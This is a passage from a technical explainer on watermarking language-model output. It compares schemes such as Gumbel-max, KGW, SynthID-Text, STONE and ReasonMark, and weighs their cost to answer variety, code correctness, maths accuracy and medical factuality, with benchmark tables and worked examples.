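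These results are for Gumbel-max, so they set an upper limit on the loss of variety in Gemini and Claude. A tournament leaves some ordinary randomness in each choice, and how close it comes to the limit depends on the number of rounds.

### Restoring variety, and what it costs

Kuditipudi and colleagues recognised in 2023 that a fixed sequence of keyed numbers would give a user the same response each time they repeated a prompt. Their software therefore starts each response at a random place in the sequence, and the detector tries every starting place. They reported that the remaining similarity between responses wasn't noticeable even with a sequence length of 256. At that length, there is still about a 16% chance that at least two of ten responses to the same prompt start at the same place and are identical.

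*GumbelSoft* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of shift with two alternatives. One skips the watermark for a random share of the words. The other, GumbelSoft, adds the keyed Gumbel noise to each logit as usual, then divides the totals by a temperature, applies the softmax and draws a word at random from the result instead of always picking the one with the highest total. Words with higher totals are still more likely to be drawn.

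In the experiment, Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model generated 50 answers to each of 20 questions. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the answers share, and is 1 when all the answers are identical. The detection score is the chance that the detector ranks a watermarked text of 100 tokens above an unwatermarked one.

| Variant | Self-BLEU | Detection score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
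| Plain Gumbel-max | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.99 |
| Skip 40% of words | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.99 |
| Random shift of up to 200 places | 0.69 | 0.64 | 1.98 |
| GumbelSoft, temperature 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 2.03 |
| GumbelSoft, temperature 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 2.22 |

Only 1.7% of the two-word sequences in the plain version's answers were distinct. Even if fifty answers were identical, the share could be as high as 2%. GumbelSoft at a temperature of 0.5 raised the share to 33% without making the watermark harder to detect. But Fu and colleagues don't report variety scores for the unmarked model, so it is unclear how much of the original variety GumbelSoft restores.

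GumbelSoft also gives up the guarantee for single answers. Its second draw adds more noise to the Gumbel noise, so the method picks unlikely words slightly too often. The effect is roughly the same as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.04 in the version with 0.3, and to 1.12 in the version with 0.5. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) modifies Gumbel-max in a similar way to get different candidates for best-of-several selection, and confirms that this version no longer preserves the model's probabilities on average.

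TextSeal's random choice between two keys keeps that guarantee. By default, Sander and colleagues use one key for 90% of the words and the other for 10%. The detector computes a score for each key and adds the scores, weighted in the same proportions. It needs about 22% more text than with a single key to reach the same confidence, or twice as much text if the software uses both keys equally.

The default setting uses one key 90% of the time and the other 10%, so two answers that reach the same window still use the same key 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Using both keys equally would lower this to 50%. Guo and colleagues show that votes at a shared window vary as much as those of a much smaller group of independent voters. With the default setting, ten answers are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

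Two keys can't improve a vote if one word decides it. They produce at most two different picks, and when these disagree, the winner is the pick from whichever key the software happened to use more often. That pick is right 60% of the time in the earlier example, the same as any single answer. This fits the trivia results, where two keys hardly improved the majority answer. Two keys do make disagreement visible, which explains why the agreement score recovered much further. They also help when picking the best of several answers. In the example, the chance of at least one good answer in five rises from 60% to 70% with the default setting and to 82.5% with equal use, still far below 99%.

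Sander and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of variety may affect brainstorming and choosing the best of several answers. They add that reinforcement learning has already left modern reasoning models with little entropy, so there may be less variety for a watermark to remove. They haven't measured how far this holds across models.

Two other remedies make the answers to one request fully independent. The provider can give each of ten answers its own key, but the detector then has to test all ten keys and use a stricter threshold to keep false positives at 1%. The provider can instead use one key and let the ten answers share a memory of used windows, but this leaves many positions unmarked. Both remedies weakened detection when Guo and colleagues tested them on mathematics solutions in JSON. The detector caught 51.6% of the responses marked with a single key and no shared memory, 33.1%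 with ten keys and 28.6% with the shared memory.

The paper's scheme, SOLO, also uses a shared memory but makes the windows less likely to coincide. Each window consists of the last two tokens and two earlier ones, which a hash selects from those 3 to 32 positions back. This raised the share of marked positions in those mathematics solutions from 53% to 68%. In 21 of 26 combinations of model, task and format, SOLO detected significantly more responses than ten separate keys did, and in 20 it detected more than the ordinary shared memory did.

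However, the memory lasts for only one request. This works for a program that requests ten answers at once, but pressing retry sends a new request, which starts with an empty memory. Changing the key every month wouldn't help either, because people usually retry within seconds.

### What the providers have disclosed

Google has disclosed the most important setting. Dathathri and colleagues report that Gemini uses the configuration that preserves single responses. So nothing in its design keeps several answers to the same prompt independent while the key stays the same. They used thirty rounds in most experiments but don't state how many Gemini uses or how often Google changes its key. The effect on a retry would be much milder with ten rounds than with thirty.

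For Claude, the number of rounds, the span of the memory and the handling of repeated requests are unknown. Anthropic's claim of no effect on creativity doesn't rule out a loss of variety because, as Keyvan points out, the human tests behind such claims compared single responses. Even a very large test of that kind would miss a loss that appears only across multiple answers.

Gloaguen and colleagues measure variety by drawing 100 answers to each prompt. Any customer could do the same with Claude, but would also need 100 answers from the same model without the watermark to compare them with, and only Anthropic can produce those.

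## Code and mathematics, where few words will do

Code and mathematics give the clearest measure of whether a watermark does harm, because a program passes its tests or fails them and a sum is right or wrong, whereas a reader may not notice that "grey" has replaced "overcast". Anthropic also makes its most confident promise about them. Once Claude has written "2 + 2 =", the company explains, normally no other answer is as good as "4", so the watermark has no choice to influence. Code often has to be exact too, so it carries less of the watermark than most prose does, and the mark appears mainly where the wording is arbitrary, as in comments. Anthropic concludes that the effect on the code itself is negligible "by definition", but its announcement gives no test results for code.

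No definition guarantees that watermarking won't break a program. The software that draws each token uses only the model's probabilities, which don't show which token would cause an error. Because these probabilities are rarely exactly 1, the risk depends on how each scheme handles a token that is nearly certain.

### Fifty nearly certain tokens

Suppose that at one step of a calculation the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 and a single wrong token the remaining 0.01. Suppose also that KGW, with δ at 2, has put the two tokens on opposite lists. If the correct token is red, the bonus multiplies the wrong token's weight by 7.39, and the probability of the correct token falls to

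0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 7.39) = 0.93.

If the correct token is green, its probability rises to 0.999. With half the vocabulary green, the token is equally likely to be green or red, so its average probability is 0.9646. The gain when it is green can't make up for the loss when it is red, because its probability could rise by at most 0.01.

A program or a proof may need many exact tokens in a row, so a small drop from 0.99 to 0.9646 at each step compounds. If fifty such tokens must all be right, the unmarked model succeeds 0.99⁵⁰ = 61% of the time and the marked one 0.9646⁵⁰ = 16%. The table applies other rules to the same fifty steps, again with the wrong token on the opposite side each time.

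| Rule | Correct token, when the key disfavours it | Correct token, when the key favours it | Average | All fifty right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 61% |
| KGW, δ = 0.5 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 57% |
| KGW, δ = 1 | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.985 | 46% |
| KGW, δ = 2 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.965 | 16% |
| SynthID-Text, one round, two candidates per match | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 61% |
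| SynthID-Text, one round, three candidates per match | 0.970 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 47% |
| Gumbel-max | 0 | 1 | 0.990 | 61% |

The distribution-preserving rules keep the full 61% on average over keys if the fifty windows of preceding tokens all differ. If some windows recur and the software doesn't mask them, errors at different steps are no longer independent. The single-token guarantee then implies only that the average lies between 50% and 99%. It can't be below 50% because fifty steps with a 1% risk each can't produce a failure more than half the time.

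A single user's results can also differ from the average. With Gumbel-max, the model always solves this problem under 61% of keys and never solves it under the other 39%, however often the user tries. Over many different problems, the model should still solve about 61% of them under one key.

The 16% figure is close to a worst case. If the 1% probability of error is spread over many wrong tokens, about half of it falls on tokens of the same colour as the correct one, and KGW gets all fifty steps right 31% of the time. Good models also often give the correct token a probability above 99%. At 99.99% per token, the unmarked model gets all fifty steps right 99.5% of the time, and KGW with opposite colours 98.1%. The loss is small, but the watermark still makes an error almost four times as likely.

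Decoding settings can remove the problem. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their combined probability to reach a chosen value p. If p is 0.95, a correct token with a probability of 0.99 is enough by itself, so the software discards the wrong token and all fifty steps succeed. SynthID-Text runs its tournament after this cut, so Anthropic's claim that the watermark has nothing to act on would then be literally true. With KGW, if the software adds the bonus before the cut, a correct token that is red falls to 0.93 and no longer reaches 0.95 by itself. The wrong token then survives, and the success rate over fifty steps is about 17%.

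Nearly certain tokens are also of little use to a detector. In a text made entirely of such tokens, KGW with δ at 2 would need about 3,450 tokens to reach an average z of 4. Over that length, the model would write about 35 wrong tokens without the watermark and about 122 with it. In the weather sentence, by comparison, a watermark became detectable after displacing the most likely word two or three times. Designers who want to mark code with green lists therefore have good reason to skip nearly certain tokens.

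### Marking only the uncertain tokens

SWEET, which Taehyun Lee and colleagues published in 2024, measures the entropy at each position and adds KGW's bonus only where the entropy is above a threshold. The detector counts green tokens only at those positions. A position where one token has a probability of 0.99 has about 0.08 bits of entropy. If the threshold is higher than that, SWEET adds no bonus there, and the 61% for the fifty steps doesn't change.

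However, some of the likely options at a high-entropy point may be wrong. If a loop needs "less than or equal to", and the model gives this a probability of 0.6 and plain "less than" 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits, so SWEET would probably add its bonus even though "less than" would break the program. With δ at 2 and the operators on opposite lists, the model picks the correct one 54% of the time on average. A distribution-preserving watermark keeps the average at 60%, so the model still makes errors, but no more often than it would without a watermark.

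Kim, Park and Han (2025), in *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, looked for such positions in real programs by measuring the entropy of different kinds of tokens with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model, on two sets of Python problems. Keywords such as "if", "for" and "while" had the highest average entropy. Operators, brackets and spacing were more predictable. On one set, 12.6% of the tokens SWEET selected for marking were syntax, mostly punctuation and spacing, even with its best settings. A missing colon can stop a program from running, and a minus in place of a plus changes its result.

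High entropy at a keyword can be harmless. A programmer can often write the same loop with "for" or "while", and the model may be undecided because both would work. But the watermarking software can't distinguish this case from one where the model is undecided about an operator.

The remedy that Kim, Park and Han propose, STONE, ignores entropy and goes by the type of token. It works in three steps:

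- The software draws a candidate token from the model's ordinary probabilities.
- If the candidate is a keyword, type name, operator, delimiter or space, the software leaves the probabilities as they are. Otherwise it adds KGW's bonus to the green tokens.
- It then draws the final token from the resulting probabilities.

The detector counts green tokens only among names, numbers, comments and other tokens outside the syntax. It is faster than SWEET because it doesn't need to compute entropy. On one benchmark it took 13 seconds, while SWEET took 101.

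The fifty-step example shows that STONE protects a program's grammar better than its content. If the nearly certain tokens are brackets and the wrong alternative is a name, the software adds the bonus in only 1% of draws, and with δ at 2 the success rate is about 60%. If the tokens are variable names or numbers, the software adds the bonus almost every time, and the rate drops to 16%, as with KGW. This difference matters because a wrong variable name can ruin a program as surely as a wrong bracket.

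Kim, Park and Han compared the schemes on four benchmarks. MBPP+ has 399 short Python problems, and the other three, in Python, C++ and Java, have 164 each. The researchers set δ to 1 on MBPP+ and 0.5 on the rest. The pass rate is the share of generated programs that pass all the tests. The detection score (AUROC) is the chance that the detector ranks a marked program above a human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

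| Benchmark | KGW: pass rate, detection score | SWEET: pass rate, detection score | STONE: pass rate, detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (Python) | 49.9%, 0.83 | 50.2%, 0.87 | 57.1%, 0.98 |
| HumanEval+ (Python) | 57.3%, 0.52 | 57.4%, 0.71 | 58.7%, 0.78 |
| HumanEvalPack (C++) | 57.6%, 0.62 | 58.4%, 0.64 | 62.2%, 0.73 |
| HumanEvalPack (Java) | 38.7%, 0.55 | 41.3%, 0.58 | 44.5%, 0.72 |

STONE leads on every benchmark in both respects. On HumanEval+, its advantage over SWEET is 1.3 percentage points, or about two problems, which could easily be due to chance. The 6.9-point gap on MBPP+ is more convincing. But the comparison leaves out the unmarked model, so it ranks the three watermarks without showing how many fewer working programs the model writes with STONE than with no watermark.

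The detection scores also make the schemes look more reliable than they are. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) reran STONE's published software with a smaller Qwen model, scoring five programs for each of the 164 HumanEval+ problems. The detection score, an average over all possible thresholds, was 0.869, higher than in the original test. But at a threshold someone might use, with a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught only 42.8% of marked programs. At 5% false positives it caught 60.4%.

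Keeping the code grammatical isn't enough either. Kim, Park and Han also tested CodeIP, an earlier scheme that predicts which type of token should come next so that the code stays grammatical. Its detection scores were between 0.94 and 0.99, but the pass rate was 9.3% on MBPP+, 1.8% on HumanEval+ and zero in C++. Kim, Park and Han developed a rival scheme, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but a drop this large still shows that grammatical code can fail to work.

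The scheme in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) parses the program as the model writes it, avoids giving the bonus to tokens that would break the grammar, and varies the size of the bonus with each token's role in the program. The paper reports a better trade-off between working code and detection than earlier methods, but slightly slower generation.

### What the distribution-preserving schemes do to code

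SWEET and STONE fix a problem caused by adding a bonus. A distribution-preserving watermark needs no list of protected tokens, because a bracket with a probability of 0.99 keeps that probability on average over keys. Sander and colleagues tested TextSeal, Meta's two-key version of Gumbel-max, with Qwen 3.5-27B and found an apparent loss on HumanEval, the original version of the 164 Python problems. The marked model solved 93.3% of the problems at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 97.0% for the unmarked model, and 94.5% at a temperature of 1, compared with 98.2%. On MBPP, the marked model scored about one point lower.

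The gap on HumanEval is six problems at each temperature. The researchers found that every program that failed only with the watermark contained a correct function that used Python's "List" type but lacked the line that imports it.

They then repeated the test with five keys, and with five random seeds for the unmarked model. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Benchmark | Unmarked | Marked, no masking | Marked, repeated windows masked |
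|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 97.1% (0.9) | 97.6% (2.4) | 97.8% (0.7) |
| MBPP | 50.2% (0.6) | 49.8% (0.4) | 49.7% (0.6) |

The loss on HumanEval disappeared, as the theory predicts for an average over keys. But without masking, the results varied more than twice as much between keys as between ordinary seeds. The missing import may explain this. Answers to coding problems tend to open in the same way, so the software may use the same keyed numbers on many problems to choose between starting with an import and starting with the function. Under an unlucky key, the model would often leave the import out. The average over keys doesn't help a customer whose provider keeps such a key, though a missing import is easy to spot and repair.

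These results give limited support to Anthropic's claim that the average effect on code is negligible. They come from a relative of Aaronson's scheme, not from SynthID-Text, and the problems require only short functions. They provide little evidence about large programs, which have many more tokens that must be exactly right.

### Rewriting programs that already work

The opposite risk is that a harmless watermark leaves too little evidence in code to be useful. To study this, Fernandez and colleagues asked a model to rewrite existing programs with the watermark on, using 164 correct solutions from HumanEval and 974 from MBPP. They restored the original function name wherever the model had changed it, then ran the tests.

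In one example, a function that identifies non-prime numbers had variables called "number", "verdict" and "divisor". The rewritten version called them "n", "result" and "i" and still worked. Its 57 tokens had a p-value of 0.0033, so unmarked text would score at least as high about once in 300 cases. This counts as detection at a 1% false positive rate, but not at the stricter 0.1% that the researchers used.

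The table shows results for Gumbel-max with four Llama models. The first figure in each cell is the share of rewritten programs that passed their tests. The second is the share of passing programs that the detector flagged at a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.2 | Temperature 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 59%, 1% | 44%, 7% | 16%, 29% |
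| Llama, 3 billion | 81%, 1% | 73%, 5% | 53%, 13% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 92%, 3% | 89%, 11% | 71%, 29% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 92%, 0% | 92%, 0% | 90%, 0% |

The largest model wrote working code at every temperature, but the detector caught essentially none of it. The 8-billion-parameter model's code became somewhat detectable only at a temperature where three in ten of its programs failed. Gumbel-max preserves the model's probabilities at any temperature, so in theory those failures come from the extra randomness rather than from the watermark. A developer who raises the temperature to make the watermark detectable will therefore get more broken programs.

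A detection rate for code means little unless it covers only working programs. At a temperature of 1.4, the detector caught 72% of all the smallest model's programs but only 29% of those that worked. Failed programs often end in repeated text, which inflates the detector's score.

Fernandez and colleagues compared other schemes on the 8-billion-parameter model, and again none achieved both a high pass rate and a high detection rate. Gumbel-max offered the best trade-off. SynthID-Text did well at moderate temperatures but broke down at higher ones, and the pass rates of KGW and SWEET fell more steeply as the watermark became stronger.

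Watermarks are hard to detect in rewritten code because the model can copy a finished solution, which makes each token more predictable than when it writes from scratch. The programs were also short, averaging 180 tokens on HumanEval and 80 on MBPP, and a watermark would be easier to detect in a long program with many comments. Even so, the results for the largest model fit Anthropic's statement that code carries less of the watermark, and suggest that a confident model's short programs may carry practically none.

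### Leaving the reasoning unmarked

In mathematics, the tokens that must be exact often come at the end of a long chain of reasoning. A reasoning model writes out its working, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before it gives the user a short answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer*, argue that a watermark in the working can make the reasoning go wrong. Their scheme, ReasonMark, watermarks only the answer.

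It uses the working as a guide to which words suit the answer. The software gives a high score to words that stay probable over many related steps and that remain among the top candidates after a close contest. It takes the highest-scoring words and looks up their embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model represents them. It then computes the direction along which these embeddings vary most. In the answer, a green token receives a bonus of

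1.5 + 3 × (similarity between the token and this direction),

where the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two. A green token with a similarity of 0 gets 1.5, and one with a similarity of 0.3 gets 2.4. The direction shifts gradually as the answer proceeds. The detector counts green tokens just as KGW's does and needs neither the working nor the prompt.

The answer can still suffer from the fifty-step problem because green tokens still get a bonus. ReasonMark's main protection is probably that the model has already worked out the result in unmarked text. The answer mostly restates that result, and the model can copy every number from the working.

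Liu and colleagues tested the scheme on two sets of mathematics problems. The first came from the 1983 to 2024 editions of AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, and the second was GSM8K, a collection of primary-school arithmetic word problems. The table shows the results for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, with δ set to 2 for the ordinary green-list schemes. "Unbiased" is an early distribution-preserving scheme, and Unigram uses one fixed green list for the whole text. The detection score is again AUROC, here as a percentage.

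| Watermark | AIME: correct | AIME: detection score | GSM8K: correct | GSM8K: detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.52% | – | 95.21% | – |
| ReasonMark | 71.34% | 99.98 | 95.14% | 96.56 |
| EWD | 71.04% | 99.94 | 94.76% | 96.41 |
| KGW | 70.67% | 98.43 | 94.16% | 94.57 |
| SWEET | 67.28% | 99.89 | 94.82% | 93.13 |
| Unbiased | 66.83% | 86.26 | 93.21% | 81.04 |
| Unigram | 57.36% | 93.62 | 94.94% | 83.07 |
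| SynthID-Text | 53.65% | 83.67 | 91.46% | 74.88 |

ReasonMark stays within 0.2 points of the unmarked model on both tests, but a difference that small means little. AIME set about 1,000 problems in those years, and even if the researchers used all of them, the margin of error on a difference between two independent scores would be about 4 points. The table also contains evidence of noise, since EWD marks text exactly as KGW does, yet their AIME scores differ by 0.37 points. ReasonMark's advantage over KGW, which the paper's abstract highlights, isn't much larger, at 0.67 points.

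KGW lost surprisingly little, given that the fifty-step example would predict very poor results for long reasoning at a δ of 2. The model was probably much more than 99% sure of the right token at most of the steps that mattered, and a reasoning model can also notice and correct a mistake before it answers. The example assumes that any wrong token ruins the answer, which is closer to the truth for a line of code than for several pages of working.

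Unigram's loss of 14 points on AIME is easier to explain. Its green list never changes, so if the key puts a common digit or symbol on the red list, the watermark makes that token less likely at every step of every problem.

The same experiment doesn't show which part of ReasonMark helps. Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, but they used ordinary web text and measured perplexity. For mathematics, the natural comparison would be a version of KGW that marked only the answer. If it did as well as ReasonMark, the elaborate guidance for the bonus would be unnecessary.

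### Two tests that disagree about SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text's AIME score is the most troubling figure in the table because it appears to contradict the proofs. A distribution-preserving watermark shouldn't lower a model's score by 18 points on average, and the drop is far too large to be sampling error. Qwen3-32B, the other model in the study, fell nearly as much, from 70.03% to 52.34%.

Other results in the study suggest a problem with the setup. On ordinary web text, SynthID-Text raised the DeepSeek model's perplexity from 10.82 to 13.22, more than KGW did. A watermark that preserves the odds should not do this on average over keys. The software may have used more than two candidates per match or handled the probabilities differently in the marked and unmarked runs, or the key may have been unlucky. Liu and colleagues also did not penalise repetition in the mathematics tests, because such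 penalties lowered accuracy with or without a watermark. Without them, the keyed numbers could have caused repetition loops in the working. ReasonMark also raised the DeepSeek model's translation score from 7.62 to 9.65, though no watermark should improve translation.

The stronger evidence points the other way. When Sander and colleagues had a smaller model from the same DeepSeek series solve 5,000 mathematics problems, SynthID-Text left the share of usable solutions almost unchanged. The margin of error on the difference is about 2 points, which rules out a loss of 18. They used ten tournament rounds, so the result may not hold for thirty.

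The tests of TextSeal on mathematics also agree with the theory. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen 3.5-27B solved at two temperatures.

| Benchmark | Marked, 0.6 | Unmarked, 0.6 | Marked, 1.0 | Unmarked, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 41.1 | 40.1 | 37.1 | 35.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 79.8 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 78.4 |
| GSM8K | 96.0 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 96.1 |

With five keys, the unmasked version averaged 40.6% on AIME and 95.6% on GSM8K, while the unmarked model averaged 41.0% and 95.9%. The main test had twelve benchmarks, which also covered code, general knowledge and common sense. Across all twelve, the marked and unmarked models both averaged 70.6% at the lower temperature. At the higher temperature, the marked model averaged 69.1% and the unmarked model 69.3%.

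The test has two limitations. Sander and colleagues capped the working at 3,000 tokens, which leaves little room for the long chains of reasoning that current models write, where repetition loops have more chances to start. The scores also depend heavily on the setup. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the same model scored about 50% in the main test and about 87% in the repeat with five keys. Comparing marked and unmarked runs is still fair if both used the same setup, but the scores aren't a reliable guide to the model's ability.

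ReasonMark's basic idea of leaving the working unmarked would still be a sensible precaution for a provider. It avoids any risk of loops there, and detection suffers little because users usually copy only the answer. Some researchers mark the working anyway, as Rieff and colleagues did with medical models. Sander and colleagues had a commercial reason to do so. If a competitor trains a new model on the marked working, the new model picks up traces of the watermark that the original developer can detect. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention whether Claude's watermark covers its working.

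### Models that don't write from left to right

The models discussed so far all write one token after another. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, often more than one at a time and in any order. The token before a blank may not exist yet when the software needs it to compute the green list, so a scheme such as KGW needs changes to work on these models.

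Tests on these models show clearer losses in arithmetic. In *DenMark*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) found that LLaDA1.5-8B solved 57.62% of GSM8K problems without a watermark and between 51.40% and 53.22% with each of four watermarks. If they used the full test set of 1,319 problems, the margin of error on each difference is about 3.8 points, so the losses of 4.4 to 6.2 points are probably real. They occurred even though the researchers had tuned every method to keep the quality of ordinary text comparable.

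*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that the effect on accuracy varied greatly between models and benchmarks, with the largest losses in general knowledge, Python programming and GSM8K. On the diffusion model Dream-7B, an existing watermark caused a catastrophic drop on GSM8K and the programming test, but the paper's own scheme did not, so the choice of scheme mattered more than the subject.

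The newest scheme of this kind learns from examples how to divide the vocabulary. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) reports that training the scheme on code and question answering raised detection on HumanEval by 4.9 points but lowered it on MBPP by 2.5. The same training reduced the accuracy loss on a difficult knowledge test from 7.9 points to 4.3. Neither loss was statistically significant, because the test was small and the larger loss was only 11 questions out of 140.

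These findings don't carry over directly to chatbots that write from left to right. LLaDA1.5-8B is also weak at arithmetic by current standards, and a watermark has more opportunities to change the next number when a model often gives several options similar probabilities.

### Agents and tool calls

The code and mathematics benchmarks above consist of self-contained problems, and the studies that use them don't measure how a watermark affects agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools such as a file editor or a search engine. Anthropic's announcement discusses code but not tool calls. This gap is serious because agents now do much of the work where exact output matters most. A tool call may need the right file path, identifier and format, and a long task can involve dozens of calls.

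Such a test should look for errors over a whole task, because an error rate too low to notice in a single function could matter a good deal over many calls. Suppose a task takes thirty calls with fifty exact tokens each, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9999 every time. Without a watermark, it gets all 1,500 tokens right 86% of the time. A distribution-preserving watermark leaves this at 86% on average over keys, while KGW with δ at 2 and opposite colours lowers it to 57%.

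A real agent can recover from many of these errors, because a failed call usually returns an error message and the agent tries again. But a fixed key could make recovery harder, even under a distribution-preserving watermark. Tool calls follow rigid templates, so the watermark may use the same keyed numbers for the file name on the second attempt as on the first. Gumbel-max will then choose the same wrong name again unless the error message makes the correct name sufficiently more probable.

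## Factual errors that accuracy scores miss

A prose answer can reach the right conclusion with an explanation that relies on a nonexistent drug, and doctors and students read the explanation as well as the conclusion. If a watermark introduced errors only into the explanations, most of the tests described so far would not detect them.

In *Factuality Beyond Coherence*, Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues (2025) looked for such damage in medical text. They had three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, continue health articles, answer patients' questions and condense long questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the results for coherence, relevance and factual accuracy. With KGW, SWEET and two distribution-preserving watermarks, the ratings fell by 3% to 37%. In one example, a passage about the decongestant pseudoephedrine digressed to amphetamine and sciatica.

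On average, relevance fell by 12.4%, coherence by 11.6% and factual accuracy by 11.1%, which doesn't support the team's conclusion that watermarks often harm facts more than fluency. One of the supposedly distribution-preserving schemes raised the main model's perplexity on question answering from 8.7 to 24.3. A watermark that preserves the distribution can't do this on average, so the marked and unmarked runs probably used different sampling settings.

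Rieff and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the Charité hospital in Berlin call the study's findings unreliable. They say it ran instruction-tuned models without the chat format those models expect, cut answers off at 25 tokens, and counted invented terms without matching unwatermarked answers for comparison. The 25-token claim seems to conflict with the study's paper, which describes answers of about 200 tokens. The detector also caught 99.5% of the main model's KGW-watermarked answers with no false positives, which would be nearly impossible with 25 tokens.

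Hastuti and colleagues found that watermarked answers contained 3.6 to 4.4 disease terms per 200 tokens that did not appear in a human-written reference text. They give no such count for unmarked answers, which would contain some too, so the figure doesn't show how many terms watermarking added. They did compare watermarked with unmarked text on a second measure, the share of terms unrelated in meaning to the reference. That share was 0.6 points higher with the distribution-preserving scheme DiPmark and 3.1 points higher with KGW.

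### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Rieff and colleagues ran a much larger test on eleven language models and seven vision-language models, which read images as well as text. The language models answered 2,000 questions from the US medical licensing exams. The vision-language models answered 2,000 specialist questions that came with scans, microscope slides or diagrams. Every model had to explain its reasoning before choosing an answer.

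The five watermarks were KGW, Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text, the perplexity-limited scheme and DiPmark. DiPmark puts the vocabulary in a keyed random order, drops the words that make up the first half of the total probability, and doubles the probability of what remains. In the weather example, "overcast", "grey" and "damp" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the words fall in that order, DiPmark drops "overcast" and the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. In the reverse order, it drops "damp" and "grey", and "overcast" rises to 1. The two results average to the original probabilities, so the scheme preserves the distribution.

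To audit the explanations, the researchers aimed for the weakest setting of each watermark that let the detector catch 99% of watermarked answers at a 1% false positive rate. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then checked each answer for invented entities, misused terms, misspellings, contradictions and other defects, without being told whether the answer was watermarked or which option was correct. A physician annotated 650 samples blind and agreed well with Gemini on invented entities (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75) but only moderately on misused terms (0.42).

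The clearest result came from Phi-4, the 14-billion-parameter model. SynthID-Text lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points, but the share of answers that combined the right letter with faulty reasoning rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. The table gives the audit's results for Phi-4 and the highest detection rate each watermark reached on this model in the main benchmark.

| Watermark | Detected | Accuracy | Right letter, faulty reasoning | Invented entities per 100 questions | Misspellings per 100 questions |
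|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.4% | 11.4% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| DiPmark | 59.8% | 80.5% | 15.0% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gumbel-max, strengthened | 98.1% | 78.9% | 17.9% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| KGW | 99.2% | 80.7% | 20.9% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Perplexity-limited scheme | 99.8% | 72.8% | 21.0% | 4.1 | 69.7 |
| SynthID-Text, five candidates per match | 99.1% | 78.2% | 26.3% | 6.9 | 10.7 |

Some watermarked answers contained words that don't exist, such as "meningritis", "pentaprazole" for the stomach drug pantoprazole, and "naftifloxacin", supposedly an antibiotic. Others misused real terms. One referred to "plutonium channels" instead of potassium channels. Another claimed that benzodiazepines keep a channel in nerve cells open for longer. Barbiturates do that, while benzodiazepines make the channel open more often. A spell-checker would catch "meningritis", but only someone with medical training would notice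 the mistake about benzodiazepines.

Watermarking can easily corrupt drug names because a model usually writes them in several tokens. If one token changes, the model finishes the name from there, and the result still looks like a drug name.

On the image questions, invented entities rose most in Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, from 1.5 to 40.7 per 100 questions with SynthID-Text. One bad answer can contain several invented entities, so the share of answers affected may be smaller than this count suggests. With KGW, the model's claims that the image supported fell from 1.15 to 1.03 per question, and those that the image contradicted rose from 0.77 to 1.14, so false claims outnumbered true ones. The larger general-purpose models showed no significant change of this kind.

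Lingshu-7B scored only 23.9% without a watermark, and guessing among five options would score 20%, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Rieff and colleagues treat its drop of only 2.1 points as a sign that accuracy scores miss harm, but the low starting score makes this weak evidence. The result for Phi-4 is stronger evidence because that model started far above chance.

When the marked and unmarked answers both chose the right letter, the judge found that up to about 40% of the pairs made mutually exclusive claims about the case. Much of this is probably ordinary variation, since two unmarked answers from a weak model would also contradict each other often. The paper doesn't give the rate for two unmarked runs, but with DiPmark on the small model MedGemma-4B, 35% of pairs contradicted each other even though the watermark hardly changed the number of invented entities.

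### What the 99% target required

SynthID-Text reached the detection target on Phi-4 only with five candidates per match. With two candidates, the distribution-preserving setting that Gemini uses, confident errors barely rose, but the detector missed about half of the answers. The rise in confident errors from 11.4% to 26.3% therefore comes from a strong watermark that no provider is known to use. That rise would matter to a company that needed to detect nearly every answer of a few hundred words.

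DiPmark did the least damage of the five watermarks, which Rieff and colleagues attribute to its guarantee. However, it didn't reach the 99% target on any model. On Phi-4 it was far weaker than the watermarks it appears to beat, so part of its advantage may come from being a weaker watermark.

Every run used a temperature of 0.7, but the strengthened form of Gumbel-max effectively raises it. This form multiplies the logarithm of each probability by 1/(1 + δ) before adding the keyed noise. Averaged over keys, this is the same as ordinary sampling at a temperature (1 + δ) times as high. At the benchmark's strongest setting, δ = 0.5, Phi-4's effective temperature was therefore 1.05. The researchers would also have needed unmarked answers at 1.05 to separate the watermark's own effect from that of the higher temperature.

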